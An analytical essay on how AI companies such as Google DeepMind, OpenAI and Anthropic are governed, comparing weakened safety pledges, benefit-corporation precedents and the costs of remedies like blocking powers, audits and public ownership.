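Google bought DeepMind, a London AI laboratory, in 2014. DeepMind's founders had asked for an ethics board to oversee the technology, and later spent years seeking more independence. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2021 that they had proposed a legal structure used by nonprofits, because they didn't think a single company should control very powerful AI. Google refused. In 2023 it merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory, and the combined unit now builds Google's commercial models.

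Companies' conduct is easier to compare than their structure if we look at promises that became inconvenient to keep. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes close relationships between the US military and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, based on records that the news site The Intercept sued to obtain.

| | Google DeepMind | OpenAI | Anthropic |
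|---|---|---|---|
| Who can put the mission first | No separate body | The Foundation | The trust, through the directors it elects |
| A promise it weakened | Google dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons or surveillance (February 2025) | It said it might relax its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk model without similar ones (April 2025) | It dropped a pledge not to train a model unless it could guarantee adequate safeguards in advance (February 2026) |
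| Military work | Yes | Yes | Yes, but it refused two uses in 2026 |
| Restraint that may have cost it money | Held back its chatbot before ChatGPT | Paused work on its strongest models in September 2026 | Delayed training by at least six weeks in November 2026 |

The weakened promises support Lévesque's argument. Google mentioned global competition in AI when it explained its change, OpenAI's new rule referred directly to rivals, and *Time* reported that Anthropic's leaders no longer saw the point of stopping alone while competitors continued. Anthropic's policy had required the board to consult the trust about changes, and nobody has reported an objection from the trustees.

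The table gives less support to the idea that financial pressure explains everything. Alphabet made a profit of about $100 billion in 2024 and could easily have afforded to keep Google's pledge on weapons. According to figures Lévesque cites, Anthropic made an operating loss of $1.26 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, yet it delayed its next model that November. Its managers chose both that delay and the earlier refusal of the Pentagon, so neither decision shows that guardians can restrain managers who want to go ahead. The three companies also differ in their founders, products and wealth, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of their structures.

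Lévesque expects listing to weaken the incentive to put mission above profit. An announcement of the research, *Coming Soon* (2026), adds that a listing also gives outsiders new tools, including shareholder activism and securities law. At Anthropic's last private valuation, shareholders together needed about $19 billion of stock to sue over the balance that a public benefit corporation (PBC) must strike. Now they need $2 million, or about 24,000 shares at the offering price. But the legal test is still very lenient toward the company, and shareholders who sued might want the company to pay less attention to its mission.

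### Benefit corporations on the stock market

Companies with less dangerous products have already traded publicly as public benefit corporations (PBCs). Veeva, which sells software to drug companies, became a PBC in February 2021 with about 99 per cent of votes cast in favour. Warby Parker, which gives away a pair of glasses for every pair it sells, listed as a PBC later that year.

Neither company has faced a choice like the one over the flawed model. Veeva's stated benefit includes making its customers' industries more productive, which is also how it earns money. Warby Parker's free glasses cost money but help sell the others. Their survival shows that investors will buy shares in a PBC when its mission rarely conflicts with its profits. Court cases add little evidence, because shareholders have rarely sued over a company's purpose. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* reports that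 several scholars doubt the statutes could hold directors to account for choosing to sacrifice everyone else's interests.

The online craft marketplace Etsy faced a harder test, having gone public in 2015 as an ordinary corporation with a B Corp certificate, the private label that Strine recommends. In 2017, under pressure from investors, it replaced its chief executive and cut more than a fifth of its staff. It then gave up the certificate, because keeping it would have meant becoming a PBC. By mid-2018 its share price had roughly quadrupled. This is close to what Hart and Zingales predict, and the rise in the share price shows why directors give in to investors.

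A company can also give up PBC status. Musk's xAI started as a benefit corporation in Nevada, but CNBC reported in 2025 that the company had dropped the status by May 2024. Musk had sued OpenAI in February 2024, accusing it of abandoning its mission. Since 2020, Delaware law has let shareholders approve such a change by a simple majority, unless the company's charter sets a higher threshold.

### Guardians who yield and guardians who answer to nobody

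The people appointed to protect a company's mission have a reason to give way whenever it becomes expensive if investors can dismiss them. But without anyone able to dismiss them, they can pursue a private cause, misjudge a danger or do their job badly and still keep their positions. Critics accused OpenAI's board of both failings within five days in 2023, first of using its power badly when it dismissed Altman without a convincing explanation, and then of giving way when it took him back.

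Ben & Jerry's independent board seemed permanent for 25 years, until a new owner changed the rules and none of the directors remained. Mittal and other former directors have challenged the changes in court. Legal protections may therefore be weaker than they look when whoever controls the money is willing to fight them.

But people other than investors could have the power to remove a guardian. A court could dismiss one for neglect or self-dealing but not for an unpopular decision, as many countries do to protect judges. Fixed terms of several years would bring in new people without letting anyone punish a guardian for a particular vote. Both would work better than Anthropic's one-year terms, which give fellow trustees a regular chance to drop someone who disagrees with them. Research on foundation-owned companies also supports some separation between the foundation's directors and the company's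 managers, which is difficult at OpenAI while most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board.

Guardians at one company have little control over its rivals. Fried and Reiter expect companies without guardians to take any profitable opportunity that a guarded company gives up. Future of Life Institute (2026) lists the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud as for-profit companies.

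### What the remedies would cost

The proposals for strengthening these structures differ mainly in who would enforce them.

| Remedy | Who could enforce it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| A mission specific enough for a court to judge | Guardians or shareholders with a right to sue | The list goes out of date |
| Power to block named actions | Guardians, with a court's help | Delays to useful products |
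| Public reports with an outside audit | Regulators and misled investors | Fees, staff time and some lost secrecy |
| Supervision by attorneys general | State governments | Public money and political influence |
| Compulsory PBC status with a voting trust | The government, then the trustees | Existing owners lose control |
| Sharing extreme profits | Whoever is entitled to the money | Lower returns for the most successful investors |
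| Public ownership | The government | The price of the company, unless the state confiscates it |

A specific mission would help with the flawed model. A judge can't measure whether a company has met a goal like "benefit humanity", but a charter could forbid releasing any model that gives attackers usable help until an independent laboratory confirms that the problem is fixed. The Ben & Jerry's dispute shows the limits of listing specific priorities. Fried and Reiter think the boycott fell outside the company's 11 priorities, while the board thought its mission required it, and the two sides settled without a final ruling. The list dated from 2000, covered dairy hormones, and didn't anticipate the 2021 dispute. An AI company's list could become outdated sooner because AI changes much faster than the ice cream business.

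Blocking powers are the most useful addition because guardians can use them before the harm occurs, but they need a court that will act quickly. The Ben & Jerry's board could prevent some uses of the trademark, and its agreement with Unilever provided for court orders to stop breaches. When the board asked for one in 2022, a federal judge refused because it hadn't shown that it would suffer irreparable harm. Patients in a hospital under attack would find that easier to show, but a charter should still say that a forbidden release stops automatically while the court decides. The law professors Fan and Nguyen propose a related rule requiring AI start-ups to have a safety committee on the board.

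An audit costs little compared with a three-month delay, and it would give the guardians information that doesn't come from managers. The audit would be more useful if a regulator chose the auditor, since Karpf's objection to evaluators who depend on the industry applies here. Securities law is a weak way to enforce the reports. Investors sued Unilever for failing to disclose the risks of the boycott, but the court dismissed the case because they hadn't shown that the company meant to deceive them or acted recklessly. Even a successful suit would compensate shareholders, not the public, and a company that truthfully reported a dangerous release would have complied with the law.

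Attorneys general can act for people who own no shares. Their authority over OpenAI comes from charity law, so it doesn't extend to Anthropic or Google. Fried and Reiter think California and Delaware could intervene if the OpenAI Foundation failed to remove directors who acted against the mission. Delaware could give its attorney general similar power over every large public benefit corporation, but the office would need specialist staff. The state also earns much of its revenue from companies that incorporate there, and a strict attorney general might drive them away.

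Requiring PBC status alone would burden companies little, but it would also change little, because directors might not use the discretion they gained. A voting trust would change more because it would elect some of the directors. Imposing one on Alphabet or Meta would take power from founders who control most of the votes, and they would surely go to court. Companies could escape a state law by moving to another state, so Congress would have to impose the requirement. Someone would also have to choose the trustees, and if the government did, it could appoint its allies.

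Sharing extreme profits with the public would reduce the temptation to gamble on an enormous win. Suppose owners keep the first $1 trillion of profit and the public gets 90 per cent of the rest. If a shortcut had a 1 per cent chance of raising total profit from $1 trillion to $5 trillion, its expected value to the owners would fall from $40 billion to $4 billion. The rule would do nothing about the flawed model, because $100 million is far below the threshold. OpenAI's experience suggests that a company shouldn't be able to renegotiate the rule when it needs new investors.

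Ackerman (2026), in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, wants the government to take over the AI companies because he thinks the technology is too dangerous to leave with their owners. In his subtitle, he offers those owners "$20 and bus fare". But the US Constitution requires fair compensation when the government takes property, and Anthropic alone was worth about $1.8 trillion at its closing price on 30 November. Buying part of each company would be cheaper, but Open Markets Institute's *The Corner Newsletter* (2026) calls government equity stakes "fundamentally unworkable". A government that owned shares would lose money whenever its own regulators delayed a product.

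Public ownership would let voters remove the people in charge, which no other remedy does. But the government isn't necessarily more cautious than the companies. In the dispute over military use of Claude, Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans. If the government had owned the company, the official who wanted the surveillance and the person who could refuse it would both have worked for the government.
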